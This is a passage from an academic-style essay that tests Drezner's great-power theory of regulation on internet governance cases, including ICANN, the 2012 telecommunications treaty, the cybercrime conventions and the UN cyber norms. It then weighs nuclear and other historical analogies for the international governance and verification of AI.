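The internet is a hard case for only part of Drezner's theory. If scholars expect engineers and companies to govern it, evidence of state control is surprising. But his theory also predicts when the great powers will agree. Adjustment costs are highest in mature industries such as farming, whose owners cannot easily move or switch business. The commercial internet of the 1990s was young and had few established rules to change, so his theory implies that agreement on its technical rules should have been easy.

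The early internet also gave the United States unusual power. US government contracts covered the administration of the root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr that computers use to find every other address. Mueller argues that this let Washington pursue its preferences without much regard for other governments. Because the internet relied on a single list under one government's contract, state power is easier to find there than the usual picture of a borderless network suggests.

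Drezner's original version has two great powers, but China's market is now large enough to count as a third, so each issue below gets two predictions. Rules count as effective if most of the governments or companies they address follow them in practice.

### Domain names

Drezner describes the creation of ICANN, which manages the root of the domain name system, as forum-shopping by the United States and Europe, which set up a different body because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, posed a problem for them. Mueller replies that ICANN was a unilateral American initiative, and that the Europeans had no real choice after winning minor concessions. If he is right, effective rules arose without a genuine agreement between the great powers, which would contradict the claim that such agreement is necessary.

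Mueller also attributes much of ICANN's design to the Internet Society, a body of engineers with business support. After the American government published its first plan in 1998, the society lobbied officials, who then moved from making specific decisions themselves to leaving them to a private corporation. This is fairly good evidence of private influence, because officials changed their position after the lobbying and in the direction the society wanted. It doesn't rule out state power as an explanation, since the government could have refused.

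The sharper test came between 2003 and 2005, at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, when the European Union openly criticised American control of ICANN. Mueller argues that Drezner's theory then predicted rival standards, so Europe should have backed an alternative root. Europe did not back one. Drezner's defenders could answer that the two powers disagreed only about who should supervise the root, and that neither wanted to split a network on which their companies depended. On this reading, the theory correctly predicts a single harmonised root. Both readings are reasonable, so the result of the test depends on whether a dispute over supervision counts as disagreement under the theory.

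The earlier contest over the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, raises a similar difficulty. According to Mueller, Drezner credits TCP/IP's victory to agreement between America and Europe, although European governments backed a competing set of protocols, OSI. The US Commerce Department promoted OSI too. Researchers and companies adopted TCP/IP because it worked and because others were using it. Government and military money paid for some of the research, but Mueller thinks the protocols often advanced despite official policy.

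Drezner replies more broadly that states delegate tasks to private bodies when it suits them. But if every private rule counts as delegation, no private rule could ever contradict the theory. One test for delegation is whether the state can take the power back or overrule its agent. In 2005 the US Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 but approved it in 2011 over the objections of several governments. In this case, governments had some influence over ICANN but could not reliably veto its decisions.

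The United States let its contract with ICANN lapse in October 2016. In 2026 ICANN still manages the DNS root, with governments in an advisory role. A United Nations review in December 2025 left this arrangement in place and made the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion meeting, permanent. China and Russia have long wanted governments to have more control, yet both still use ICANN's root. This is hard to reconcile with a three-power version of the theory. A researcher could reconcile them by inferring China's interests from its conduct, but that would make the prediction true by definition.

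### The telecommunications treaty of 2012

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on cross-border telephone traffic. They disagreed mainly about how much say the ITU should have over the internet. China, Russia and many developing countries wanted it to have a larger role, which the United States and the European Union opposed. *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) gives the result as 89 to 55 against the Western side, which included Japan and India. The 89 states signed the new text and the 55 did not, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

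Drezner's theory predicts club standards if two great powers agree and many other states object. Counting China as a third great power changes the prediction to rival standards, since each side had allies. The prediction of rival standards fits the text of the treaty. The revised regulations took effect in 2015 for states that had accepted them, and the others still follow the 1988 version. ITU expert groups have since failed to agree on whether to revise them again.

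But someone interested in the internet rather than the treaty could code the outcome differently. Domain names stayed with ICANN, as the Western powers wanted, and every country kept using them. The treaty said very little about the internet, and its most disputed passage went into a non-binding resolution, so "sham" is also a defensible label. Nye warns against seeing the result as a contest between democracies and dictatorships, because some of the 89 were developing countries concerned with sovereignty or the interests of their telephone companies.

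### Two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires members to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and to help one another collect evidence. The Council of Europe drafted it with American participation. Russia, China and many former colonies objected to obligations they saw as intrusions on their sovereignty, and to rules that Europeans had written. A club emerged, as the original theory predicts. Nye counted 42 ratifications in May 2014, and the convention now has about 80 parties, including Brazil and Nigeria. This growth suggests that states outside the original group also came to see benefits in it.

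In 2019 the United Nations General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to draft a global convention. The United States and the EU's members voted against. In Drezner's theory, weaker states can block action in universal organisations but cannot create effective rules against the great powers' wishes. The vote itself does not contradict this, because starting negotiations does not create effective rules.

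The Western governments joined the talks, and in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. Many of its offences resemble those in the Budapest Convention, and it contains human rights safeguards that Western delegations had demanded. But it also lets states ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which rights groups fear will help governments pursue critics abroad. Drezner's theory can explain why the content moved towards American and European preferences, but it explains less well why the United States and Europe, which already had the Budapest Convention, accepted a second treaty they had not wanted.

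More than 60 states signed the UN convention in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and is open for signature until the end of 2026, so it is too early to say whether it is effective. If China counts as a great power, two competing conventions look like rival standards, although they overlap heavily and a state can join both.

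### Norms for states' cyber operations

The great powers clearly disagreed about cyber rules before states adopted the eleven voluntary norms of 2015. *What Great Powers Make It* (2013) quotes Adam Segal and Matthew Waxman, who called a comprehensive worldwide treaty on cybersecurity "a pipe dream". They described the United States and European democracies as divided from China and Russia over whether the laws of war apply to cyber attacks, whether states may block information from their citizens, and what role private bodies should have.

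A group of United Nations experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, nevertheless agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 on the norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States and its allies later blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. If they are right, Russia broke the norm within months of its expert endorsing it.

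A three-power theory predicts sham standards here, and norms without enforcement fit that label. The two-power theory does worse, because it predicts that norms on which the United States and Europe broadly agreed would be effective, at least among a club that could press others to comply. But access to American or European markets gives little leverage over a foreign intelligence service. Drezner built his theory to explain economic regulation, so a critic who counts this failure against him may be repeating Geddes's mistake of testing a theory outside its scope. Defenders who exclude the case for that reason would also have to give up the three-power version's success.

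Even the outcome is hard to code. Nye rates compliance with norms on war and sabotage as low in his table but calls it mixed in his text. He may have had different conduct in mind in each place, since he mentions both the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and press reports that the United States held back from cyber attacks for fear of harming civilians.

The norms are still voluntary in 2026. The experts agreed on them in 2015 but failed to reach agreement in 2017. A year later the General Assembly created two parallel groups, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, which took over in 2026. The forum can discuss the norms and possible new rules but cannot punish a state that breaks them.

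### Export controls on intrusion software

In 2013, Wassenaar's members added intrusion software, which includes tools for secretly taking data from phones and computers, to their control lists. According to Nye, the controls were meant to stop sales of spyware to authoritarian countries. The 41 members at the time included the United States, nearly all EU countries and Russia, but not China or Israel. Since the two original great powers agreed, the theory predicts harmonised or club standards.

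A club formed, but its members did not act together. The European Union applied the controls from the end of 2014. The American government proposed its version in May 2015 and withdrew it after security researchers and companies objected that they would need licences to share information about software flaws across borders. Wassenaar's members narrowed the definitions in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. This delay supports Drezner's account of how domestic groups raise adjustment costs. It also shows that agreement at an international meeting is poor evidence that a bargaining core exists, because the United States had agreed in 2013 to controls that its industry would not accept.

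The controls remain in force in 2026, but they have not ended the trade. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold its Pegasus spyware to governments that reportedly used it against journalists and dissidents. In 2021 the United States restricted American exports to the company, and in 2024 Britain and France began a separate voluntary process on commercial hacking tools. If the United States and Europe really agreed from the start, the continuing trade counts against the claim that their agreement is sufficient. If the United States did not really agree until 2022, the agreement has had a few years to take effect, with unimpressive results so far.

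### One case or several?

The table lists the naming dispute as a disagreement between the great powers, as Mueller does. "Partly" means that the outcome fits the prediction in form but not in effect, or that it is too early to tell.

| Issue | Prediction with two powers | Prediction with China added | Outcome by 2026 | Does it fit? (two powers / three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names since 2003 | Rival | Rival or sham | One root that everyone uses | No / No |
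| Telecommunications treaty | Club | Rival | Two versions side by side | Partly / Yes |
| Budapest Convention | Club | Rival | A growing club | Yes / Partly |
| UN cybercrime convention | No effective universal treaty | Rival | Adopted, effect unknown | Partly / Partly |
| UN norms for cyber operations | Harmonised or club | Sham | Universal norms without enforcement | No / Yes |
| Intrusion software | Harmonised or club | Rival | A club with limited effect | Partly / No |

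The two-power version of the theory has one clear success in six cases, and the three-power version has two. The three-power version gains another success if the cybercrime conventions are combined into one case, because together they look like rival standards, but only two partial successes if they are counted separately. If a researcher treats the whole internet as one case and asks whether the United States and Europe protected the arrangements they cared about most, the theory passes, since ICANN survived. If the question is whether the internet has effective common rules, the answer depends on which rules the researcher means.

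Nye compares seven cyber issues by how coherent their rules are, how many actors accept them, how large a part private actors play, and how far people comply. He rates compliance as high for domain names and technical standards, mixed for crime and privacy, and low for war, espionage, content control and human rights. Someone who studied only one issue could therefore conclude that international cooperation on the internet works or that it hardly exists, depending on whether they chose domain names or espionage.

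The best unit of analysis is the one across which the supposed cause varies. In Drezner's theory, the cause is the great powers' interests, which differ between domain names and cybercrime, so each issue should be a separate case. Drezner does this himself when he separates technical rules from privacy and free speech. But six issues do not provide six independent tests, because some of them are connected. The dispute in Dubai was partly about ICANN, and Russia promoted the UN convention as an alternative to Budapest. Vaynman and Volpe code cyber weapons as one technology, which suits their theory because distinguishability is a property of the technology, but this coding would be too coarse for Drezner's theory.

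The issues also differ in how hard they are for a theory of state power. Domain names are the hardest because a private body runs them, and the theory's record is weakest there. It does better on treaties, criminal law and military operations, where almost everyone expects governments to be in charge. By Levy's logic, success in an easy case and failure in a hard one both change beliefs only a little. The internet therefore gives weak support to the general claim that powerful states shape the rules. Drezner's claim about a necessary and sufficient condition is stricter, and one clear exception would refute it. The founding of ICANN is the best candidate for such an exception, if records confirm that European governments accepted it only because they had no choice.

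### Private authority and the regime complex

Theories of private authority hold that engineers and companies can govern without states, because they have the expertise and users follow them voluntarily. These theories should explain the governance of domain names and protocols best and that of military operations worst. *Internet Governance* (2015) describes how private governance of domain names came under strain because the names are valuable. Once decisions about them created profits, managing them was no longer purely technical, and governments of developing countries became dissatisfied with ICANN.

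In March 2022 ICANN refused a Ukrainian request to remove Russia's domains from the root. This shows that ICANN can turn down a government, but neither the United States nor the European Union had made the request. A real test of private authority would be a joint demand from those two that the technical community opposed.

Nye instead describes a regime complex, a loosely linked set of regimes with no single hierarchy above them. Domain names have a coherent regime, while other issues fall partly under trade law, the laws of war or human rights treaties. The loose links let governments cooperate on one issue while disagreeing on another. For example, China and the United States can trade over the internet despite their disagreement about censorship. The loose links also create gaps, and Raymond (2016) warns in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance* that the complex is not guaranteed to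 develop in ways that keep the internet stable. He recommends institutions for repairing disruptions and thinks they would be useful even if states banned attacks.

The regime complex describes all six issues, but this is a weak test because it would describe almost any untidy set of rules. Nye's expectation that cyberspace would remain a regime complex for some time is easier to contradict, since a single comprehensive treaty would be enough. It has held so far, as the UN convention added another instrument without replacing the Budapest Convention. Nye explains why issues differ by rational interests, power and changing ideas, which he regards as complementary. He argues, for instance, that a regime exists for domain names because states see large gains in cooperating, and that none exists for espionage because their interests diverge. Nye agrees with Drezner that interests are important,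 but his explanation doesn't require the largest markets to lead.

We can distinguish the two accounts by looking at who creates new institutions. In a second essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner predicted that more great powers would lead to more new forums and more forum shopping. The parallel UN groups of 2018 and the second cybercrime convention support this prediction. But Russia proposed the convention and one of the two groups, and its market is far smaller than those of the United States, the European Union or China. It succeeded by winning majorities in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote.

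## Judging the lessons that AI studies draw from past regimes

Applying Drezner's theory of economic regulation to cyber operations already stretched it. Writers who draw lessons for AI from the nuclear or chemical regime apply a finding much further from the cases that produced it. Inferring that what held in past cases will hold in a new one is called a transfer.

### What a transfer claims

Applying a lesson from a past regime to AI is an argument by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), someone making such an argument starts from known similarities between a source and a target, adds a further feature of the source, and infers that the target has the same feature or a similar one. When someone proposes an IAEA for AI, nuclear technology is the source and AI is the target. The known similarities are that both are dual-use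 and could do enormous harm. The further feature is that inspections helped to control nuclear technology.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns. Vertical relations are the connections within a column, such as one thing causing another. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These horizontal relations are real, but they support his conclusion only if there is also a vertical relation connecting such features to life on earth.

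John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant made an analogy's conclusion a little more probable, so a longer list of similarities would make a better argument. Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, instead requires a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection in the target case. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) likewise defines an analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Computer chips and uranium look nothing alike, for example, but they are analogous if a few suppliers can withhold either from people who cannot do without it.

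### Checking a transfer in four steps

Bartha's two requirements suggest a procedure:

1. State the mechanism that produced the result in the past case.
2. List its scope conditions, the circumstances that the mechanism needed.
3. Ask which of these conditions hold for AI.
4. Ask whether each missing condition weakens the conclusion or destroys it.

One claim is that controlling advanced chips would slow the spread of dangerous AI, as controlling enriched uranium and plutonium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Such controls work by having suppliers withhold an input. They require that no builder can do without the input, that few suppliers make it, and that each new copy of the product needs more of it.

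The first two conditions hold in part. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes how one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number that a developer needs. The third condition fails, because a trained model is software that its holder can copy. This failure hardly matters to the claim that chip controls limit who can train a new system, but a single leaked model could disprove the claim that they limit who can possess one.

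To put the fourth step in numbers, let *a* be the chance of the result when a condition holds and *b* the chance when it does not. If *a* is 60 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent, the conclusion is weaker without the condition. If *b* is 5 per cent, the conclusion has almost no support without it. A researcher can estimate *b* only from cases in which the condition was absent, so someone who has studied a single regime can't know it.

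The more conditions a mechanism needs, the less likely it is that all of them hold for AI. If it needs four independent conditions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four hold. An argument can therefore be weak even if it lists many similarities between AI and the past case. But showing that a lesson doesn't transfer to AI removes only one reason for believing its conclusion, which may still be true for other reasons.

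### How leaders choose analogies

Governments seldom reason this carefully about the past. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that leaders use historical analogies to work out what to do, not merely to justify decisions they have already made. He studied the American decision to intervene in Vietnam in 1965, using newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. He concluded that three analogies could account for the choices: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu, the battle France lost in Vietnam in 1954.

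Documents from private meetings are good evidence for this argument because officials there were not trying to persuade the public. An adviser might still have picked an analogy to persuade colleagues, though.

Khong also drew on social psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly. In *Afghanistanization*, Hornstein (2021) quotes Khong's finding that policymakers select analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities" to the situation they face, and uses it to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. The habit of choosing whatever analogy comes to mind most easily probably also contributed to the comparison.

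The nuclear comparison would attract people with either habit, since the bomb is the most familiar example of a dangerous technology. But an analogy picked for a poor reason may still have the right vertical relation, so Khong's work is a reason to check the comparison rather than reject it.

### What 43 studies took from the nuclear case

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She left out works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendation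 for AI.

She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- The early years of a powerful technology. Katja Grace, for example, studied how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, with at best limited or ambiguous success.
- International security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model.
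- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from the licensing of nuclear power stations, liability for accidents and the reporting of incidents.

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually object that nuclear technology and AI are too different. Hatz replies that many authors use the comparison in ways that do not require close similarity. They borrow concepts from it, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. They also draw warnings from it about what fails. The comparison also widens the range of options people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

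The number of works that found the analogy useful is weak evidence of whether it is useful. A study that found no lessons for AI in nuclear history would have had trouble qualifying for inclusion, since it might offer no recommendation. This is selection on the outcome again, although it doesn't undermine Hatz's main purpose, which is to map how people use the analogy.

### Do these uses amount to evidence?

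Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Hatz's first use is conceptual. Researchers can use the phrase "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" to work out what to look for, such as whether each side could find and disable the other's data centres, but they cannot answer that question from the record of nuclear deterrence.

The wider range of options found in past cases is evidence only of what people were willing to propose. The Baruch Plan, for example, shows that a government can formally offer to give up a monopoly on a powerful weapon, but not that rivals will accept the offer.

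A warning drawn from a past case is a prediction, so it needs the same check as any other lesson. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind, because Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. The warning is fairly strong because the project was a most-likely case for secrecy, with isolated sites, wartime discipline and government control. If secrets leaked there, they will probably leak from a company. Several of the Soviet Union's best sources were scientists who sympathised with communism, and AI companies may have no equivalent. That would weaken the conclusion but not overturn it, because spies can also recruit with money and break into computers.

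Hatz counts it as a further kind of warning when a policy that worked for nuclear technology turns out not to suit AI. This is useful to know, but the evidence for it comes from facts about AI, and the nuclear case only raises the question of whether the policy would carry over.

### Matching kinds of AI to past technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and also because they differ from one another. Choosing cases that people already cite favours familiar ones, though choosing varied cases gives some protection against this bias.

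| Technology | Is it dangerous? | Is it dual-use? | Is it hard to develop? | Does it need physical assets that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The dual-use entry for genetic engineering refers to the 1970s. Vermeer then matches kinds of AI to these technologies. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on controllable hardware. The internet's model, in which private bodies set standards by consensus, may suit AI that poses minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, he suggests the genetic engineering model and advises caution about the encryption model.

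Vermeer acknowledges in a footnote that his description of the first kind of AI would also fit automated vehicles. No international agency tries to stop their spread, so the characteristics he describes cannot be enough to explain how states govern nuclear technology. He also points to the widespread agreement that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. That agreement should therefore be one of the conditions, and he doubts that it exists for AI.

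The match with genetic engineering has a different problem. In the table, genetic engineering differs from encryption only in dual use and physical assets. Vermeer calls AI dual-use and expects that control of hardware may fail if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers. If they can, AI resembles encryption in both respects. Vermeer reasonably prefers the genetic model because it led to better results, but those results are no reason to expect it to work for AI.

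To judge whether a past approach would work for AI, a researcher has to look at how it worked. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that research could resume under safety rules. Vermeer attributes their success to a small field that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. By 2018 the field was larger, the commercial stakes were higher and experts disagreed about the ethics. That year a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, despite guidelines and public warnings against the practice. Several conditions had changed, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of consensus, but the difference fits Vermeer's explanation.

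He finds no similar consensus on AI. In 2023, developers ignored an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, including many who had signed it. Voluntary restraint works only if nearly everyone agrees with it, so without consensus the lesson doesn't apply to AI unless governments add penalties, as China did when it sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

The warning from encryption holds up better. American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still obtained it, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. The controls also led manufacturers to build in weak "export-grade" encryption, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. The controls were weakened because software crosses borders easily and buyers can turn to foreign suppliers. Both conditions also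 hold for AI models that anyone can download.

### An IAEA for AI

Like Altman, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the IAEA as a guide for governing AI. The supporters covered in Hatz's review want a similar agency for AI to set safety standards, conduct research, help countries use the technology, and carry out inspections. These functions work in different ways. Standards work when users gain by following them, and assistance works when the agency has something valuable to give. Inspections require something that inspectors can count and governments that will let them in.

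Critics list several conditions that nuclear inspections depended on and that AI lacks, including the shared sense of danger after Hiroshima. It is doubtful that inspections depended on this sense of danger, since the Baruch Plan failed while Hiroshima was still recent. Röhrlich adds that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the agency's founders as the future of AI looks to policymakers now.

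A second missing condition is state control, because companies lead the development of AI. This difference need not prevent international governance of AI, since the chemical convention's inspectors already visit private plants, and it may even help. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that firms are vulnerable to law in a way states are not, and that even governments behind in technology can fine them heavily. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take more control as AI becomes more powerful, which would remove this advantage.

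Software is also harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster. Whether inspectors could count chips instead is mainly a technical question.

The most damaging difference between the nuclear and AI cases is who would have to admit inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. An agency with the IAEA's reach could therefore help stop advanced AI from spreading to other countries, but it would leave the countries that build it largely alone. Anyone who wants to restrain those countries needs a different precedent, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which brought inspectors to American and Soviet sites.

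Hatz finds that many authors would rather combine functions from several institutions, including the IAEA, the climate science panel and the aviation agency, than copy any single one. This avoids some of the differences between AI and past cases, but it can stop the borrowed functions from working, because the parts of an institution may depend on one another. For instance, states accepted IAEA inspections partly in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The IAEA's record is therefore weaker evidence for a hybrid that borrows the inspections without the help.

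### The claim about substitutes

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The pattern is plausible because a government will hesitate to give up a weapon that nothing else can replace. If AI has no substitute, the record is a bad sign for agreements that limit its development.

They list arms control treaties since 1868 and discuss three apparent exceptions. The table gives their replies for those three, then replies a defender could make for three other treaties on the list.

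| Agreement | What it restricted | How the claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | They had little military use, and the treaty covers deployment, not development |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A whole class of weapons | Nuclear weapons were a superior substitute |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | The defences would not have changed the strategic balance |
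| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Large warships | Navies could turn to cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | A class of missiles, with inspections | Missiles on submarines and aircraft could reach the same targets |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A whole class of weapons, with inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons could replace them |

Each reply is reasonable, and the one on biological weapons rests on the right kind of evidence. British analysts had judged that these weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" compared with the hydrogen bomb. But armed forces usually have more than one way to destroy a target, so someone who already knows that a treaty exists can nearly always find a substitute for the weapon it limits. The words "powerful", "development" and "clear" can also be interpreted to exclude counterexamples.

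A definition fixed in advance would close them. A weapon might count as having a ready substitute only if military plans from before the talks assigned its main task to another weapon already in service. Battleships in 1922 would probably fail this test, because most admirals still considered them the core of a fleet. The naval treaty would then contradict the claim. A defender of the claim could answer that the treaty limited the number of familiar ships, not the development of a new technology. But the treaty also banned battleships above 35,000 tons, which stopped navies from building larger designs.

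A narrower version of the claim is safer and may still be true, namely that major powers have never accepted verified limits on a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The naval treaty is not an exception because it had no inspections, and the two treaties with inspections covered weapons that arguably had substitutes. But few powerful weapons lack a substitute, so there have been few chances for an exception. If attempts to agree verified limits on such weapons succeeded a quarter of the time, three attempts would all fail 42 per cent of the time.

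A list of signed treaties can supply an exception to a claim about necessary conditions, but it cannot show that substitutes make agreement more likely, because it leaves out failures. Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes include failures, so they would be good for testing whether substitutes have this effect, if someone who did not know the outcomes coded the substitutes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues are more careful with the option they think has the best precedent, a non-proliferation regime with norms of use. They ask whether states could share AI's benefits without sharing the technology, whether AI will make mass destruction easier, and whether the incentive to take risks will decline as AI improves. That incentive declined for nuclear weapons because once both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, an extra warhead added little. They conclude that if it doesn't decline for AI, limiting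 the number of countries with the technology won't make it safe. They consider it too early to say which kind of regime is most feasible.

### The objection that AI is general-purpose

The critics at AI Frontiers reject the nuclear framework altogether, partly because AI lacks an input that suppliers can control. They also argue that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas the main geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Finally, they argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while AI's value rises continuously with its performance.

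AI's generality is a serious problem for an agreement that covers all of AI, but an agreement could cover only part of it. The IAEA, for example, monitors nuclear material, not all of physics. Negotiators could limit a particular military use, or the development of only the most powerful systems, and leave most commercial AI alone. This works only if the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. If the same model can be used both to design medicines and to attack computer networks, narrowing the agreement does much less to solve the problem.

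Continuous value rules out copying the NPT's simple division between states that have the bomb and states that do not, but it still allows limits. The critics' own examples of continuous value include aircraft carriers, and the interwar naval treaties limited their total tonnage. Continuous value may even make small violations less tempting, because a state gains little from each one. But it also means that no level is an obvious place to set the limit, so states can argue about every number.

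The critics accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI's value binary, but in 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to ordinary AI products than to the systems that worry most supporters of a nuclear model, so the two sides are partly arguing about different technologies.

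Some researchers prefer to build on the example of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. This also applies a lesson from one field to another. Aviation standards work largely because each country wants its aircraft to be able to land in the others, so an airline that ignores the standards loses business. Much of commercial AI has a similar incentive, since a product that meets common standards can sell in more countries. That incentive fails where a government expects to gain by secretly building a more powerful system than its rivals have.

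## Applying the findings to advanced AI

Whether a government could secretly build a more powerful AI system than its rivals depends on what those rivals can observe. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that rivals could observe enough. At the end of their study of weapon technologies, they forecast that attempts to control military AI will fail.

Vaynman and Volpe reason from the two properties they coded. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, because the signs of its purpose lie in the software. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to examine a system's inner workings. But AI is becoming part of many weapons and products, so the inspector could discover weaknesses in things the agreement didn't cover, and governments will refuse to take that risk. They expect this problem to remain even when states understand better what AI can do.

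They therefore suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what capabilities they possess. Other states would then need to see only the effects of an action. They acknowledge the drawback that a response can come only after the damage.

### Does the forecast transfer?

Checking whether a finding applies to advanced AI starts with the mechanism behind it, which here is the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. This conflict arises only if military and civilian AI look alike, AI is highly integrated, and the agreement requires someone to tell military from civilian use. AI as a whole plausibly meets the first two conditions, but whether the third holds depends on what states agree to limit, because that determines what inspectors must distinguish.

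A ban on military AI would require inspectors to distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which is difficult. A limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model would avoid this problem because it would apply equally to armies and drug companies, though it may fail for other reasons.

Nuclear inspections work similarly, because the IAEA accounts for nuclear material whatever its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe also coded nuclear technology narrowly, as the capacity to produce material for bombs rather than every use of the atom. A researcher can likewise divide AI into chips and data centres, large training runs, model weights and deployed systems.

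### Coding four parts of AI

The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's codebook to each part and adds a column on whether outsiders can see how much of that part a state has.

| Part of AI | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Can outsiders see how much there is? | Integration | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | No | Yes, at large sites | High | No ban on military use, but a cap on total capacity is possible |
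| Large training runs | No | Only with access to records | Disputed | Narrow limits with intrusive inspections, or none |
| Model weights | No | No | High | Dead zone |
| Deployed systems | Seldom | Seldom | High | Dead zone, except for some rules on behaviour |

The most advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the largest data centres hold many thousands of them and use as much electricity as a town. The buildings and their cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Outsiders can't tell whether the chips are being used to design medicines or plan air strikes, so civilian and military uses count as indistinguishable for the purpose of a military ban. Integration is high because one data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry. But inspectors who only count chips don't need to know what the chips are used for. A cap on computing capacity therefore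 resembles the agreements on warships and aircraft, which relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections.

Training runs are harder to code. From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Only a few organisations can afford the largest runs, which suggests low integration, but each run produces a model with uses across the economy, and developers guard their training methods closely. A low integration score would group training with nuclear technology, where states sometimes accept intrusive inspections, while a high score would put it in the dead zone. The codebook has no formula for choosing between these scores, so two careful coders could make opposite forecasts.

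Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as files that fit on portable drives, and copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone who has them can adapt a civilian model to a military task with a little further training. Enforcing a limit on possession would require searching computers everywhere. Publication is easier to govern, because anyone can see when a company offers its weights for download.

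Deployed AI systems range from office assistants to software that guides drones. An update can change what a system does overnight, and observers can't tell what software a drone is running by looking at it. States are therefore unlikely to be able to verify limits on possessing such software, which leaves them with rules on behaviour.

### What rules on behaviour can achieve

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping adopted a rule of this kind in Shenzhen in November 2026, if the American account is right. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The rule does not limit chips or models, but it goes further than a November 2024 understanding in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision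 to use nuclear weapons.

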